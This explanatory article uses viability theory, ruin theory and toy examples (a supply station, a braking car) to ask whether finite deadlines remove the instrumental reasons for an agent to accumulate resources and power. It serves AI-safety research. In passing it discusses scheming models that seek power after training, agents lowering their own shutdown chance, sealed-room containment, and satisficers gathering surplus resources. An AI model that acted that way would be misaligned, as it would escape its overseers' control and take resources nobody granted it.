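# Finite planning horizons and the value of resources for staying within constraints

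## The question and the terms it needs

In control theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its situation and acts on it. In some tasks, the agent must make a quantity as large as possible, such as profit or points in a game. In others, it only has to keep something within limits for a while, such as a boiler's pressure between two marks until the morning shift arrives, or a spacecraft's battery above a minimum until the mission ends. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued that capable agents with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and power. Their best-known examples are open-ended goals, like making as many paperclips as possible. It is less clear whether the argument also applies to an agent that only has to stay within limits until a known deadline.

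### States, limits and reserves

Such questions are usually modeled mathematically as a Markov decision process, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) lay out in full in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. At each time step, the world is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action, and a fixed rule called the dynamics uses the state and action to determine the next state, or the odds over possible next states. The agent may also receive a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

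A small example will serve throughout. A station holds x units of some supply, loses one unit a step, and must never fall below zero. Its state is x. Its actions are to sit idle or, where the example allows it, to collect more. The constraint set K, the set of states that the agent must not leave, contains every stock of zero or more. The deadline T is the last step at which the limit binds. With 12 units and a deadline of 10, the station can sit idle and finish with 2 to spare. With 8 units and no intake it reaches zero at step 8 and breaks the limit at step 9. (Mathematicians call the set of starting states from which success is possible a viability kernel.)

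A reserve is something the agent holds and draws on to stay in K, such as the station's stock of units in the tank. Power is broader. It is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and it would include control over the depot that fills the tank or over the people who could switch the station off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats resources, information and the agent's own survival as forms of power. Alexander Turner and colleagues have developed a formal measure of power, which they write POWER.

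Keeping within a constraint ranks outcomes differently from maximising a quantity. A constraint divides histories into those that stayed in K until T and those that left it, and all the successes rank equally. A station that stays in K and finishes with 2 units has done as well as one that finishes with 2,000, whereas an agent that maximises its stock would rank the second outcome higher.

The contrast is less clear when chance is involved. If storms can drain the station by unpredictable amounts, staying in K becomes a matter of probability, and whoever writes the goal must ask for either a sufficient probability, say 99%, or the highest attainable. The second option is maximisation again, although a probability cannot exceed one, and an agent with that goal may still find a use for one more unit when it is already very safe.

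### The instrumental convergence thesis

A thing has instrumental value when it helps to reach a goal, whatever its worth in itself. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that having them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

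Bostrom's argument about resources depends on how useful they are and how easily an agent can get them. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any project, and self-reproducing probes could bring in distant supplies with little effort beyond the first launch. He applies this even to an agent that cares only about one small region of space, which could use outside resources to compute better plans for the region and build stronger defences around it. Such an agent's goal is close to a constraint goal, but Bostrom gives it no end date.

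Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis joins two claims, that certain things would be useful for an agent's goals and that agents will therefore pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he has other values too. He most doubts the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A deadline first affects whether more resources would be useful. If nothing beyond a modest stock could help before time runs out, a well-reasoning agent has no instrumental reason to get more, so Thorstad's worry about the step from usefulness to pursuit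 does not arise.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) carefully states the intuition that the thesis does not apply to bounded tasks. It describes an agent that works in episodes, each a single bounded run of a task, and picks actions only to raise its reward in the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then the operator has handed out all of that episode's reward, so no change to the outside world could have earned the agent more.

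That argument depends heavily on the room. Its one door lets no information out while shut, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode at once, with zero reward for any remaining steps. Without the room, an agent with a network connection and a week-long episode could acquire servers on Monday that earn it reward by Friday. A short episode makes outside resources useless to the agent only if their benefits cannot reach it before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues also claim only that the agent loses its interest in outside power in the limit of many episodes, and the algorithm as written requires far too much computation to run.

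An example from Bostrom points to the opposite conclusion. An agent with the goal "to make 32 paperclips" could make them and then keep acquiring resources without limit to recheck their number and specifications. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is reason enough to continue if the agent gives up nothing it values and has no better option. The goal limits the number of paperclips but sets no deadline. Adding one would at least stop the checking, though the agent could still accumulate safeguards before then.

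### Necessary, permitted, ruled out

People who say that a modest goal "gives no reason" to acquire resources may mean quite different things, as the example of the station shows.

Acquisition is necessary for a goal when every course of action that achieves the goal includes it. A station with 8 units and a deadline of 10 must take in at least two more, one in time for step 9 and another in time for step 10.

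Acquisition is permitted when the agent can achieve the goal with or without it. With 12 units and the same deadline, the agent can achieve the goal by sitting idle or by collecting a thousand units that nobody will ever use. The goal doesn't determine which it does, so the choice must depend on something else, whether another goal, a penalty for effort, or a habit from training.

Acquisition is ruled out when every course of action that includes it fails. Suppose the only way to collect is to build a collector that uses 3 units at the start and delivers nothing before step 15. A station that starts with 12 units and builds the collector has 9 left, so it breaks the limit at step 10. An upper limit on the stock would also rule out any intake that pushed the stock above it.

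The same definitions work under uncertainty when the goal is stated in terms of probability. If the station must have at least a 99% chance of success, acquisition is necessary when no policy without it reaches 99%. If the station must make its chance of success as high as possible, acquisition is necessary whenever it improves the best attainable chance, however slightly. This second kind of goal gives the paperclip agent a reason for its endless tests. A deadline can make acquisition unnecessary without ruling it out, so a safety argument that needs acquisition to be ruled out cannot rest on showing that it is unnecessary.

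### Four senses of "horizon"

The word "horizon" has at least four meanings in this field, and they come apart in practice.

A deadline is part of an agent's goal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses it through the weights on future rewards, which drop to zero at a final step, so nothing later counts for the agent.

Lookahead depth is the number of steps an agent simulates before it acts. It is part of the planning method, so an engineer can change it without changing the agent's goal. *HaM-World* (2026) tested different depths on four simulated control tasks, with the trained network held fixed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance was 8.8% to 85.8% below that of the planner's normal setting on three of the four tasks, because errors in the predicted future compound. Engineers may well choose a short lookahead because the agent's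 model of the world is poor, so an observer can infer little from that choice about what the agent is trying to achieve.

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The discount factor an agent plans with can differ from the one its designers use to judge it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines agents that plan with the smaller of the two as a remedy for an inaccurate model.

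The length of a training episode may have nothing to do with the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish time limits that are part of the task from limits that designers impose only to give the agent varied experience. For the second kind, they adjusted the learning rule. When the limit cuts an episode short, the rule uses the agent's own estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would have followed, which a careless implementation would count as zero. With this rule, an agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to control a simulated hopping robot and then kept it hopping for at least a million steps. A model's goals might also extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants power afterwards.

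All four can have different values in a single system. *TD-MPC2* (2023), for example, presents a learning method for simulated control and tests it on tasks including those in DMControl, a suite in which a simulated body has to stand, walk, run or reach for something.

| Sense of "horizon" | What it settles | TD-MPC2 on DMControl |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the goal | When outcomes stop counting | None |
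| Lookahead depth | How far each plan reaches | 3 steps |
| Discount factor | How fast later rewards lose weight | 0.99, or roughly 100 steps |
| Training episode | When the environment resets | 500 steps |

The designers derived the discount factor from the episode length, using a rule of thumb that sets the discounting horizon to a fifth of the episode and keeps it between 20 and 200 steps. The system plans only three steps ahead, but it can still account for step 50 because learned estimates of value cover what lies beyond the plan's end. Without such estimates, a short lookahead seriously harms planning. For example, a station with a deadline of 100 and a lookahead of 3 would detect no problem until it was down to two units, although its goal had given it reason to collect long before.

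### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor g can also be read as the chance that the world continues after each step, whatever the agent does. The chance that it is still running at step k is then g^k, so a reward r at that step has an expected value of g^k × r, the same value that discounting gives it. An agent that discounts and runs forever therefore ranks policies in the same order as one that does not discount but may stop at any step. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of steps, 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

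*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an industrial example in which engineers sample a process hourly and expect it to last 20 years with 70% probability. Twenty years is 175,200 steps, and solving g^175,200 = 0.7 gives g ≈ 0.999998. The effective horizon is then about 56 years.

The figure 1/(1 − g) is one convention for the effective horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also counts the steps until half of the remaining weight has passed, which takes 7 steps for g = 0.9. Counting until 99% has passed takes 44. A deadline of 10 gives step 11 no weight, whereas an effective horizon of 10 leaves about 35% of the total weight beyond the first ten steps, and no step's weight ever reaches zero. Bostrom makes a related point that an agent that discounts exponentially need not reach a date after which gathering more stops being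 worthwhile, because the same factor shrinks both the value of a far-off acquisition and the value of what the agent must give up to make it.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the second reading may be inaccurate where the chance of ending depends on the state or on the agent's actions. This applies to an agent that can make its own shutdown less likely, and a fixed g cannot represent what the agent would gain by doing so.

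For constraints, the effect of discounting depends largely on how the designer rewards success. Suppose the station receives a single point at step T if its stock has never fallen below zero. Discounting then multiplies every policy's score by the same g^T, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states this result as a theorem for tasks of fixed length. Discounting does favour quick success when a task ends as soon as the agent succeeds, but an agent can't finish early when the task is to stay within limits until a deadline. Now suppose the station earns one point for every step it spends in K, with g = 0.9 and a deadline of 100. The last fifty steps carry about half a percent of the total weight, so running out of stock at step 50 barely lowers the station's discounted score.

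## How the set of safe starting states depends on the horizon

Viability kernels are the central idea of viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. The finite-horizon viability kernel is the set of starting states from which some course of action keeps the state in K for T steps. For the infinite-horizon kernel, some course of action must keep the state in K forever. An agent that starts in either kernel can still leave K by choosing badly, because a state belongs to the kernel if even one course of action works.

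Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, list practical problems of this kind, such as keeping an aircraft from stalling, holding a patient's anaesthesia at the right depth, and preventing a factory's stock from running out. They note that the finite-horizon kernel is useful when safety matters only for a fixed period, or when the infinite-horizon kernel is empty because no starting state is safe forever. Control engineers also call the infinite-horizon kernel the maximal controlled-invariant set, because it is the largest set within K that the agent can stay inside indefinitely from any state in it.

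Because the kernel depends on which actions the agent has, we can test whether the agent needs to gather resources by computing the kernel twice, once with all of its actions and once without those that gather resources. If a state is only in the first kernel, the agent must gather resources to succeed from it. For example, the station with 8 units and a deadline of 10 is in the kernel only if it can draw on a depot. Whether a shorter deadline removes this need therefore depends on how the two kernels change with T.

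### Building the kernel backwards

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, give a recursion that starts at the deadline and works back. Write V_k for the kernel with a deadline of k steps. With no steps left, the agent only has to be in K now, so V_0 = K. Each later set follows from the one before it:

V_(k+1) = the states in K from which some action leads into V_k.

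For the station without a depot, V_0 is the set of stocks x ≥ 0. Each step uses one unit, so only a stock of at least one is still in V_0 after a step, and V_1 is x ≥ 1. Likewise, V_2 is x ≥ 2, and the kernel for a deadline of T is x ≥ T.

As k grows, V_k can lose starting states but never gain any. A course of action that keeps the state in K for eleven steps also keeps it there for ten, so every state in V_11 is also in V_10.

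Sometimes the sets stop shrinking. If V_11 = V_10, then from every state in V_10 some action leads back into V_10. An agent can choose such an action at every step and never leave V_10, so all of V_10 belongs to the infinite-horizon kernel. No state outside V_10 belongs to it, because from there the agent fails within ten steps. The same argument works for any k, so once two successive sets are equal, the recursion has reached the infinite-horizon kernel.

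Ocaña Anaya and colleagues use this to solve a model of two fish species, applied to hake and anchovy off Peru. In each period a manager chooses how hard to fish each species, and both stocks and both catches must stay at or above their minimums. The main assumption is that when both stocks are at their minimum and the boats take only the minimum catch, neither stock declines. The recursion then converges after one step, and the kernel contains exactly the states from which minimum catches would leave both stocks at or above their minimum one period later. From any such state the manager can fish both stocks down to their minimum and then hold them at or above it forever. The safe starting stocks are therefore the same for a one-period horizon as for an infinite one.

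### A car and a wall

For a braking car, the requirement levels off more gradually. The car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s each second. Its state is its speed and its distance from the wall, and K contains every state in which the distance is zero or more. The driver does best to brake as hard as possible. In the first second the car covers 17.5 m and slows to 15 m/s. In the next three seconds it covers 12.5 m, 7.5 m and 2.5 m, and then it stops.

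| Deadline | Distance covered in the last second | Starting distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 2 s | 12.5 m | 30 m |
| 3 s | 7.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 4 s | 2.5 m | 40 m |
| 5 s or more | 0 m | 40 m |

The recursion gives the same figures. To stay clear of the wall for two seconds, the car must be in a state after one second from which it can stay clear for another second. It is then moving at 15 m/s and needs 12.5 m for that second. Adding the 17.5 m it covered in the first second gives 30 m. In general, a car with speed v and braking a needs vT − aT²/2 metres for deadlines T up to v/a seconds, and v²/(2a) metres for any longer deadline.

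This car therefore needs as much distance for a four-second deadline as for an infinite one, and cutting the deadline from a year to a minute would make no difference. At higher speeds, the required distance levels off at a longer deadline. A car at 30 m/s needs 90 m, but only for deadlines of six seconds or more. If the model has no top speed, the kernel as a whole keeps changing as the deadline grows, even though the required distance at each speed eventually stops increasing.

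The bare station's kernel, by contrast, is x ≥ T, so each extra step before the deadline requires one more unit. Its infinite-horizon kernel is empty because any stock eventually runs out. The two systems differ because the car can stop and stay stopped without using any resource, while the station has no state it can hold this way. If a depot supplies the station with one unit per step, the station can replace each unit as it uses it, so V_1 = V_0 and every state in K is safe forever.

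A deadline therefore reduces what an agent needs only if it comes before the agent could have settled into a state it can maintain. For the car, the deadline must come within four seconds. For the bare station, any deadline reduces the need, because without one the drain never ends.

### When the recursion never settles

In a simple model of a pencil balanced on its tip, the lean doubles at every step if nobody touches the pencil. Here K contains every lean between −1 and 1. To stay in K for one step, the pencil must start with a lean between −1/2 and 1/2, and to stay for ten steps, it must start within 1/1024 of upright. Each further step halves the range of safe starting leans, so the range never stops shrinking, and only an exactly upright pencil is safe forever. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) covers recursions of this kind for systems without control inputs. It gives no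 general guarantee that they finish in a finite number of steps, but fairly mild conditions on the dynamics and the constraint set are enough to ensure that they do.

In the pencil example, the upright position is the only state in every finite-horizon kernel V_k, and it is also the only state that lasts forever. In other systems, a state can be in every V_k but not in the infinite-horizon kernel. Suppose an agent must choose a whole number n at the start and then dies after n steps. It can meet any finite deadline by choosing a large enough n, so its starting state is in every finite-horizon kernel. But the infinite-horizon kernel is empty, because every number it could choose is finite.

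*Minkowski games* (Le Roux, Pauly and Raskin, 2016) constructs such a case with ordinary movement in a bounded space. The player's first move sets a step size of 1, 1/2, 1/4 or any smaller number in the series. Each later move raises one coordinate by that amount, and the coordinate may not exceed 1. A player who starts at zero and picks 1/1024 can make 1,024 such moves within the limit. A smaller step allows more moves, but every step size in the series allows only finitely many. A step size of zero would let the player continue forever, but the series approaches zero without including it.

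A compactness condition rules out such gaps. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, considers an agent that must stay in a region whatever disturbances occur. He shows that a state can be safe for every finite number of steps and still not be safe forever, because the right control may depend on how many steps remain. He also shows that this cannot happen if the sets of state-action pairs that keep the agent safe for n steps are compact from some n onwards. That condition holds, for example, when the region and the set of available actions are both closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and disturbances are added to the next state. Under the same condition, the finite-horizon kernel also gets arbitrarily close to the infinite-horizon one as the horizon grows.

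The limit is also correct when there are only finitely many states and actions, because Bertsekas's recursion then ends after finitely many steps. Le Roux and colleagues prove that having finitely many moves is enough, even in a continuous space. Each deadline has an opening move that works for it, and since there are infinitely many deadlines but only finitely many moves, at least one move must work for arbitrarily long deadlines. In the countdown example, choosing 5 works only for deadlines up to 5, and no choice works for all deadlines.

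The finiteness result applies to the station if its tank has a limited size and its contents are counted in whole units. If the tank holds at most 100 units, only a full tank meets a deadline of 100 and no starting level meets a deadline of 101, so the recursion reaches the empty set and stops. With an unlimited tank, every finite-horizon kernel contains some states, but only because the model allows stocks of any size.

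Real machines have limited stocks and finite controls, so countdown cases matter mostly when we reason about idealised models. In such models, "this agent can meet any deadline we set" may not imply "this agent could carry on indefinitely". That inference needs compactness or finiteness, and a model with unlimited resources or infinitely many options may have neither.

### Safe until the deadline, lost afterwards

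Unless the recursion has settled, some states are in the finite-horizon kernel but not in the infinite-horizon one. From these states the agent can reach the deadline safely but must fail at some later time. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 35 m from the wall, with a deadline of two seconds. At full braking it travels 30 m in that time, so it fully achieves its goal of avoiding the wall until the deadline. But it is then 5 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s, and it needs 10 m to stop. It hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later, at roughly 7 m/s.

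An agent can also put itself in that position. Suppose the car starts 60 m from the wall, well inside the infinite-horizon kernel. A driver who only has to avoid a crash for two seconds can still leave the brakes alone, which brings the car to 20 m from the wall at full speed. Stopping takes 40 m, so a crash that was avoidable at the start is now unavoidable. If braking had even a small downside, such as wear on the pads, a driver who cared about nothing after the deadline would prefer to coast.

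A short deadline lowers what the agent needs at the start, but it also removes any reason within the goal to leave things in a sustainable state. If someone extends the deadline halfway through, the agent may already have made the longer task impossible. In the coasting example, if the driver were given one extra second at the two-second mark, they could still stay clear until the new deadline, since that takes 17.5 m and the car has 20 m. With two extra seconds they could not, since staying clear for that long takes 30 m.

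### Sets that grow with the horizon

The horizon has the opposite effect when the agent must reach something. In research on legged robots, capturability is the ability of a pushed robot to come to a stop without falling, and the horizon is a number of footsteps. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) traces the idea back to viability theory, in which a robot's state is viable if at least one trajectory from it never leads to a fall. A robot can recover without taking a step if its footprint covers a capture point, a spot on the ground where it can hold its centre of pressure and gradually come to rest.

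*Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) describes recovery in several steps with a recursion in which a robot that needs N steps to stop can take one step to a state from which it needs N − 1. The set of states from which a robot can stop in N steps or fewer grows with N, because a robot that can stop in two steps or fewer can also stop in three or fewer.

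The car example shows how much the two kinds of task can differ at the same horizon. A driver travelling at 20 m/s needs 37.5 m to stay clear of the wall for three seconds, but cannot come to a standstill within three seconds from any distance, because braking to a stop takes four. With a horizon of four seconds, both tasks require 40 m.

For tasks that require reaching a state, a shorter deadline may increase what the agent needs. An agent travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s² can stop in four seconds if it has 40 m of road. To stop in two seconds, it would need brakes twice as strong. The claim that short deadlines weaken the reason to gather resources applies most naturally to tasks that require staying within limits. Designers often combine the two kinds of task, as when a robot must stay upright and also reach its charger by noon.

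As the horizon grows, the two families of sets often converge to the infinite-horizon kernel. The finite-horizon kernels shrink towards it from outside, while the sets of states from which the agent can reach safety expand towards it from inside. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes the inner family for control systems with a target region in which they can remain. Each set in this family is controlled-invariant, so a designer can stop the calculation early and still have a set that the agent can stay inside forever. If the constraint set is closed and bounded, these sets converge to the maximal controlled-invariant set. If the designer instead stops computing the finite-horizon kernels early, the result may include states that are safe only for a while.

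For a simple model that treats a walking robot as an inverted pendulum, *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) reports that computing the states from which the robot can stop in any number of steps amounts to computing the viability kernel. *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees* (2020) notes that the two sets differ slightly, since only the kernel includes its boundary. A robot exactly on the boundary can avoid ever falling but can never stop.

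Elsewhere the gap can be large. An aeroplane with unlimited fuel could circle safely for years, but it cannot come to rest in the air. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, therefore assume that a robot arm is safe forever exactly when it can reach a state of rest. They argue that most robot arms satisfy this assumption, which seems reasonable for a machine strong enough to hold itself still against gravity.

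Knowing the infinite-horizon kernel in advance also lets an agent with a short lookahead stay safe over a long period. The walking controller in *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees* plans only two footsteps ahead, but it keeps the robot's state within computed bounds on the kernel of a simplified model. As long as the model is accurate, every plan leaves the robot in a state from which it can continue walking. Other walking controllers get a similar guarantee by constraining the last state of each plan.

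### Kernels under uncertainty

When the outcome of an action depends on chance, there may be no policy that is certain to succeed. In *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, Doyen and De Lara (2018) define the stochastic viability kernel as the set of starting states from which some policy keeps the state in K until T with probability at least b, a chosen confidence level such as 90% or 99%. The policy may respond to what happens along the way.

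The calculation again runs backwards from the deadline. At step T the chance of success is one for states in K and zero for all others. One step earlier, the agent's best chance from a state in K comes from the action with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible disturbances. Repeating this back to the start gives the best attainable chance for every starting state, and the kernel is the set of states where that chance is at least b. For a station that faces storms, the same calculation gives the size of the stock that a given b requires.

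In an example from Doyen and De Lara, the middle of the safe range is a more dangerous place to start than either edge. A number must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step the agent must move it up or down by one, and noise occasionally pushes it one further in either direction. From −1 or 1, the agent can move the number to 0, and noise can then push it only as far as an edge. From 0, the agent has to move it to an edge, where noise in the same direction pushes it out of the range.

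Suppose noise pushes upwards 1% of the time and downwards 1% of the time, and b is 90%. Applying the recursion puts all three states in the kernel for every deadline up to 20. At a deadline of 21, state 0 drops out because its best chance is 89.7%, while −1 and 1 remain with 90.4%. At 22 the kernel is empty. Over longer periods the best attainable chance falls by about half a percent per step and approaches zero, so for any b above zero the kernel becomes empty at some deadline. A small risk that the agent can't eliminate therefore acts much like the station's steady loss of stock. Anything that lowers the risk is useful to such an agent if its deadline is long enough for the risk to build up.

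### Computing kernels

The standard numerical method lays a grid over the state space and applies the recursion to every cell. A longer deadline adds relatively little computation, since each extra step means one more pass over the grid. Extra dimensions add far more. With 100 cells per dimension, a grid in two dimensions has 10,000 cells, one in four dimensions has 100 million, and one in six has a trillion. Kaynama and Oishi put the practical limit of such methods at three or four dimensions.

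One way round this is to divide the system into smaller parts. Kaynama and Oishi prove that this gives the exact kernel when the parts evolve independently and have separate controls and limits. They also give an example where it fails because the parts share a control. Two quantities must each stay between −1 and 1, and both drift outwards at a rate equal to their current value. A single control pushes one up and the other down by the same amount. When both quantities are at 1, holding either one in place needs the control at full strength, but in opposite directions. The control could therefore keep either quantity within its limits, but not both. An agent with several constraints and one limited resource may face the same problem, so analysing its constraints one at a time can make it appear safer than it is.

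Grids also introduce errors. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that a kernel computed on a grid of limited resolution may include unsafe states. Their method calculates lower and upper bounds on how safe each cell is, allowing for the grid's error, then splits the cells that the bounds leave undecided and repeats the calculation. They tested it on five systems with at most five dimensions.

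La Rocca and colleagues train a neural network instead of using a full grid. Their program searches for states exactly on the kernel's boundary, and the network learns the boundary from these. On simulated robot arms with states of up to six dimensions, the method was more than twice as accurate as earlier ones for the same computing time. Tabbara and colleagues note that neural approximations like this usually come with no guarantee of correctness. An AI system that acts through software, money and other people has a state with far more than six dimensions, so nobody can calculate its kernel directly. Claims about what it needs to meet a deadline therefore rest on simplified models like the car and the station.

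Le Roux and colleagues study agents whose moves are imprecise, and an opponent chooses where each move lands within the range of imprecision. They prove that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can determine in every case whether such an agent can stay safe forever. This holds even when the agent has finitely many moves and linear inequalities describe both the moves and the safe region. The recursion eventually identifies every starting state from which the agent must fail, because that failure comes within a finite number of steps. But if the agent can stay safe forever from a starting state, the recursion may run forever without confirming it.

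## How large a reserve a fixed period calls for

If the station loses one unit at every step, it needs exactly one unit for each step before its deadline. If gains and losses are random, a reserve can only give it some chance of lasting that long. Let V(x) be the best attainable chance of staying in K until T when starting with x units, which Doyen and De Lara's backward recursion computes. The value of a reserve of x units is V(x) − V(0), the chance it adds compared with starting empty. The value of one more unit is V(x + 1) − V(x).

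For the steady drain and a deadline of 10, V is zero for any stock below 10 and one for any stock of 10 or more. The tenth unit turns certain failure into certain success, and no other unit changes V. A drain of d units per step requires a reserve of dT, so doubling the deadline T doubles the reserve.

### Noise without a trend

Now suppose the station's intake matches its use on average, but random gains and losses with a standard deviation of s units move the stock at each step. The gains and losses partly cancel, so after T steps the stock has typically moved by about s√T, much less than sT. The reserve needed to cover a fall of that size therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps before the deadline.

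Ruin theory, the branch of insurance mathematics that studies how likely an insurer is to run out of capital, gives the exact chance. Dȩbicki, Hashorva and Krystecki (2020), in *Finite-Time Ruin Probability for Correlated Brownian Motions*, state the standard formula for an insurer with some starting capital, a steady premium income and fluctuating claims. For the station, let m be the average surplus of intake over use per step. The chance of running out by step T is

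Φ(−(x + mT)/(s√T)) + exp(−2mx/s²) × Φ(−(x − mT)/(s√T)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

When intake and use balance, m is zero and the two terms are equal. The chance of lasting is then

1 − 2Φ(−x/(s√T)) = erf(x/(s√(2T))),

where erf is the error function, which measures how much of a bell curve lies within a given distance of its centre. The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. If we imagine the stock continuing to fluctuate after it first reaches zero, it is as likely to finish above zero as below. The chance of reaching zero at some point is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it.

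With s = 1 and T = 100, a reserve of 10 gives a 68% chance of lasting, 20 gives 95%, and 30 gives 99.7%. To keep the same chance over a period four times as long, the station needs only twice the reserve.

The formula assumes the stock moves continuously, so it slightly underestimates the chance that the reserve lasts when a station's stock changes only once per step. If a fair coin flip determines whether the station gains or loses one unit at each step, 10 units have a 73% chance of lasting 100 steps.

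A shorter deadline always improves the station's chance of not failing, but it can raise or lower the value of one more unit. For a station that holds 10 units, an eleventh adds 0.06 percentage points to that chance when the deadline is 9 steps, 4.6 points when it is 100, and 0.8 points when it is 10,000. The extra unit adds most when s√T is about equal to the reserve, and little when the station is already safe or very likely to fail anyway. Cutting the deadline from 10,000 steps to 100 therefore makes this station much safer but gives it more reason to collect the next unit, while cutting it to 9 almost removes that reason.

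### A surplus and no deadline

Without a deadline, pure noise eventually exhausts any reserve the station holds. A stock of 30 has a 99.7% chance of lasting 100 steps, but only 24% for 10,000 steps and 2.4% for a million.

Even a small average surplus changes this. If m is positive, then as T grows the first term of the ruin formula goes to zero and the second goes to exp(−2mx/s²), which is the chance that the station ever runs out. A station that survives the early steps tends to build up stock, so later dips are increasingly unlikely to reach zero. With m = 0.1 and s = 1, a reserve of 23 units keeps the chance of eventual ruin at 1%, and each further 11.5 units cuts it by a factor of ten. Halving the surplus doubles the reserve needed for the same level of safety.

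The table gives the reserve needed for a 99% chance of lasting, with s = 1 in the two noisy cases.

| Deadline | Steady drain of 1 per step | Noise, no surplus | Noise, surplus of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25.8 | 17.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 51.5 | 22.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 258 | 23.0 |
| None | No reserve is enough | No reserve is enough | 23.0 |

In the last column, removing a 100-step deadline raises the required reserve by less than six units. An endless task may therefore need only a modest reserve, provided the agent's average income exceeds its consumption. To secure that income, the agent may have to acquire something, such as a collector or a supply contract.

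A station can also face a drain and noise together. If it loses an average of one unit per step and s = 1, it needs about 124 units for a 99% chance of lasting 100 steps, 100 for the drain and 24 for the noise. For 10,000 steps it needs about 10,233, so over long periods the drain accounts for nearly all of the reserve.

These figures depend on shocks being independent and mostly moderate. Rare disasters can require a much larger reserve. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a storm that destroys 200 units, the chance of at least one storm in 100 steps is about 9.5%. To be 95% safe, a station then needs a reserve of more than 200 units, even if ordinary noise would require only 20. An agent unsure how bad the worst shock could be may therefore have reason to hold far more than past fluctuations suggest.

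Redundancy can be an alternative to a bigger stock. Dȩbicki and colleagues mainly study the chance that two insurance portfolios both fail, which for independent portfolios is the product of the separate chances. Suppose the station has two independent stores of 10 units, either of which can keep it running. Each store has a 32% chance of failing within 100 steps, but the chance that both fail is 10%. Shocks that tend to hit both stores at once would reduce this benefit.

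### Enough, or as much as possible

An agent that accepts a given probability of success needs to acquire resources only up to a definite level. For the station with pure noise, s = 1 and T = 100, a 95% chance of success requires a reserve of 19.6 units, and acquiring more is permitted but not necessary.

If the goal is to maximize the probability, the formula gives no stopping point, because each extra unit still raises the probability. Going from 20 units to 21 adds about one percentage point, from 30 to 31 adds 0.08 points, and from 50 to 51 adds roughly one chance in four million. The same problem leads to the endless rechecking of Bostrom's 32 paperclips.

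This result depends on the bell curve, which gives some probability to losses of any size. The coin-flip station can lose at most one unit per step, so 100 units guarantee that it lasts 100 steps, and even a maximiser gains nothing from a 101st unit. A real agent could reason this way only if it were certain of such a limit on its losses, which it seldom could be.

A maximiser also stops collecting resources when the drawbacks of collecting more outweigh the benefit. If collecting each unit carries a one-in-a-million risk of breaking the constraint, this happens at about 47 units. That is a modest stock, though still more than twice what the agent content with 95% would hold. A maximiser is dangerous when collecting extra resources has almost no drawbacks, as Bostrom assumes for an agent with mature technology.

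Alexander Turner has argued that satisficers, agents that accept any sufficiently good option, also tend to seek power. His satisficer chooses with equal probability among all outcomes that meet its threshold. Suppose the station with 12 units, a steady drain and a deadline of 10 can collect any whole number of units from 1 to 1,000. Sitting idle leads to one outcome, while collecting can lead to 1,000 others. All 1,001 outcomes satisfy the constraint, so a satisficer of Turner's kind would collect something 1,000 times out of 1,001, even though the station already has enough to reach the deadline.

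Turner's general claim concerns the goals produced by taking any assignment of utilities to outcomes and shuffling which outcome gets which utility. If the outcomes available with power contain several copies of those available without it, then under most of these goals the satisficer is more likely to choose an outcome that requires power.

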